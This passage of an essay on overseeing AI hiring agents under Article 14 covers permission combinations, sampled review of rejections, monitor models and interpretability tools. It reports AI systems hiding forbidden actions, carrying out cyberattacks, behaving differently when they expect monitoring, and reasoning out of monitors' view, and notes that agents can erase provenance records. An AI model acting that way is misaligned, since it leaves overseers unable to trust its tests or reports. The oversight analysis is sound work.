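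Limits on individual actions do not prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. Janssen gives the example of a firm with two agents, one allowed to read confidential files about a planned deal and the other allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Each stays within its permissions, but the firm has a serious problem if information from the files reaches the traders. In recruitment, one agent might read applicants' requests for wheelchair access to book suitable rooms, while another ranks the applicants. If the second can read the first one's notes, disability may affect the ranking even though both agents stay within their permissions.

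A person can also approve selected steps, ideally those that nobody can undo. Among the 3,000 actions, these would be the 480 rejections. Reading each application for three minutes would take 24 hours, which an employer might accept when hiring surgeons but not warehouse staff. Approving them all with a single button would make the approval meaningless. Instead, the software could hold every rejection for two days while the recruiter reads a random 50. If 5 per cent of the rejections are wrong, the sample has a better than 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and she can then keep the rest on hold. She has to be good at reading CVs to notice the mistake, but she does not have to understand the agent.

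When nobody can act in time, the main options are preset limits and review afterwards. The draft European standard covers this case in a separate clause. Janssen considers occasional audits inadequate on their own, because an audit happens once while an agent keeps choosing new courses of action. Reviewers also need a record of where information came from, or they cannot tell whether the wheelchair request reached the ranking. An agent can destroy that record by summarising its notes before passing them on.

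Monitoring software can help with the volume. A second model might read the agent's log and written reasoning and send the recruiter a summary or an alert. This may be the only way to keep up with thousands of actions, but the recruiter then has to know what the monitor misses. If it overlooks a wrong rejection, its summary looks the same as if there had been no error. The provider should therefore test the monitor by planting errors, as AESIA recommends for testing human overseers. The monitor also depends on the agent's written reasoning being a reasonable guide to what the agent does.

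### What interpretability research can offer now

Relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning to oversee it is becoming riskier. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of a research team at Anthropic, that reading them may catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of the reasoning happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

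*Interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, is the main source of mechanistic understanding. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. If the researchers with the best access to these models are not concentrating on a full explanation, "properly understand" in Article 14 can hardly mean that a recruiter must have one.

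Others are more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire announced that people can now understand most neurons in very large models. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the result important but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved. For oversight, this caution seems right, because a label for each part does not explain how the parts together gave one applicant 76 and another 62.

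The tools closest to practical use translate a model's internal activity into text. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models together. One describes in words the numbers that make up the studied model's internal state, and the other tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test although its output did not mention this.

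If a system can recognise a test and behaves differently in real use, people who rely on testing can learn little from good results about how it will treat applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they do not expect it.

The descriptions can be wrong because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

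In recruitment, these tools could help the provider decide what to test. They can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. An engineer might find that the model infers an applicant's gender from a CV without a name. To find out whether gender changed the score, the engineer would still need a behavioural test, changing the details that reveal gender and comparing the scores.

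Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can use such a tool, so a provider that rents a closed model over the internet normally cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for popular open models. Punzi and colleagues note that open models give providers more evidence to document, but that closed models still perform better. A provider may therefore have to choose between a slightly better ranking and one whose faults it can investigate.

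Understanding how ranking software behaves is probably enough to oversee it if the provider fixes the model version and keeps testing the whole system, and if the recruiter judges a sample of the CVs herself, including rejected ones. Behavioural understanding is not enough for an agent with broad permissions, because its next action may be unlike anything in its record. Interpretability cannot yet provide the missing understanding, and the specialists who use it will mostly work for the model developer rather than with the recruiter. For now, the honest way for a provider to meet Article 14 is to restrict the agent enough that its overseers' knowledge of its behaviour is sufficient.
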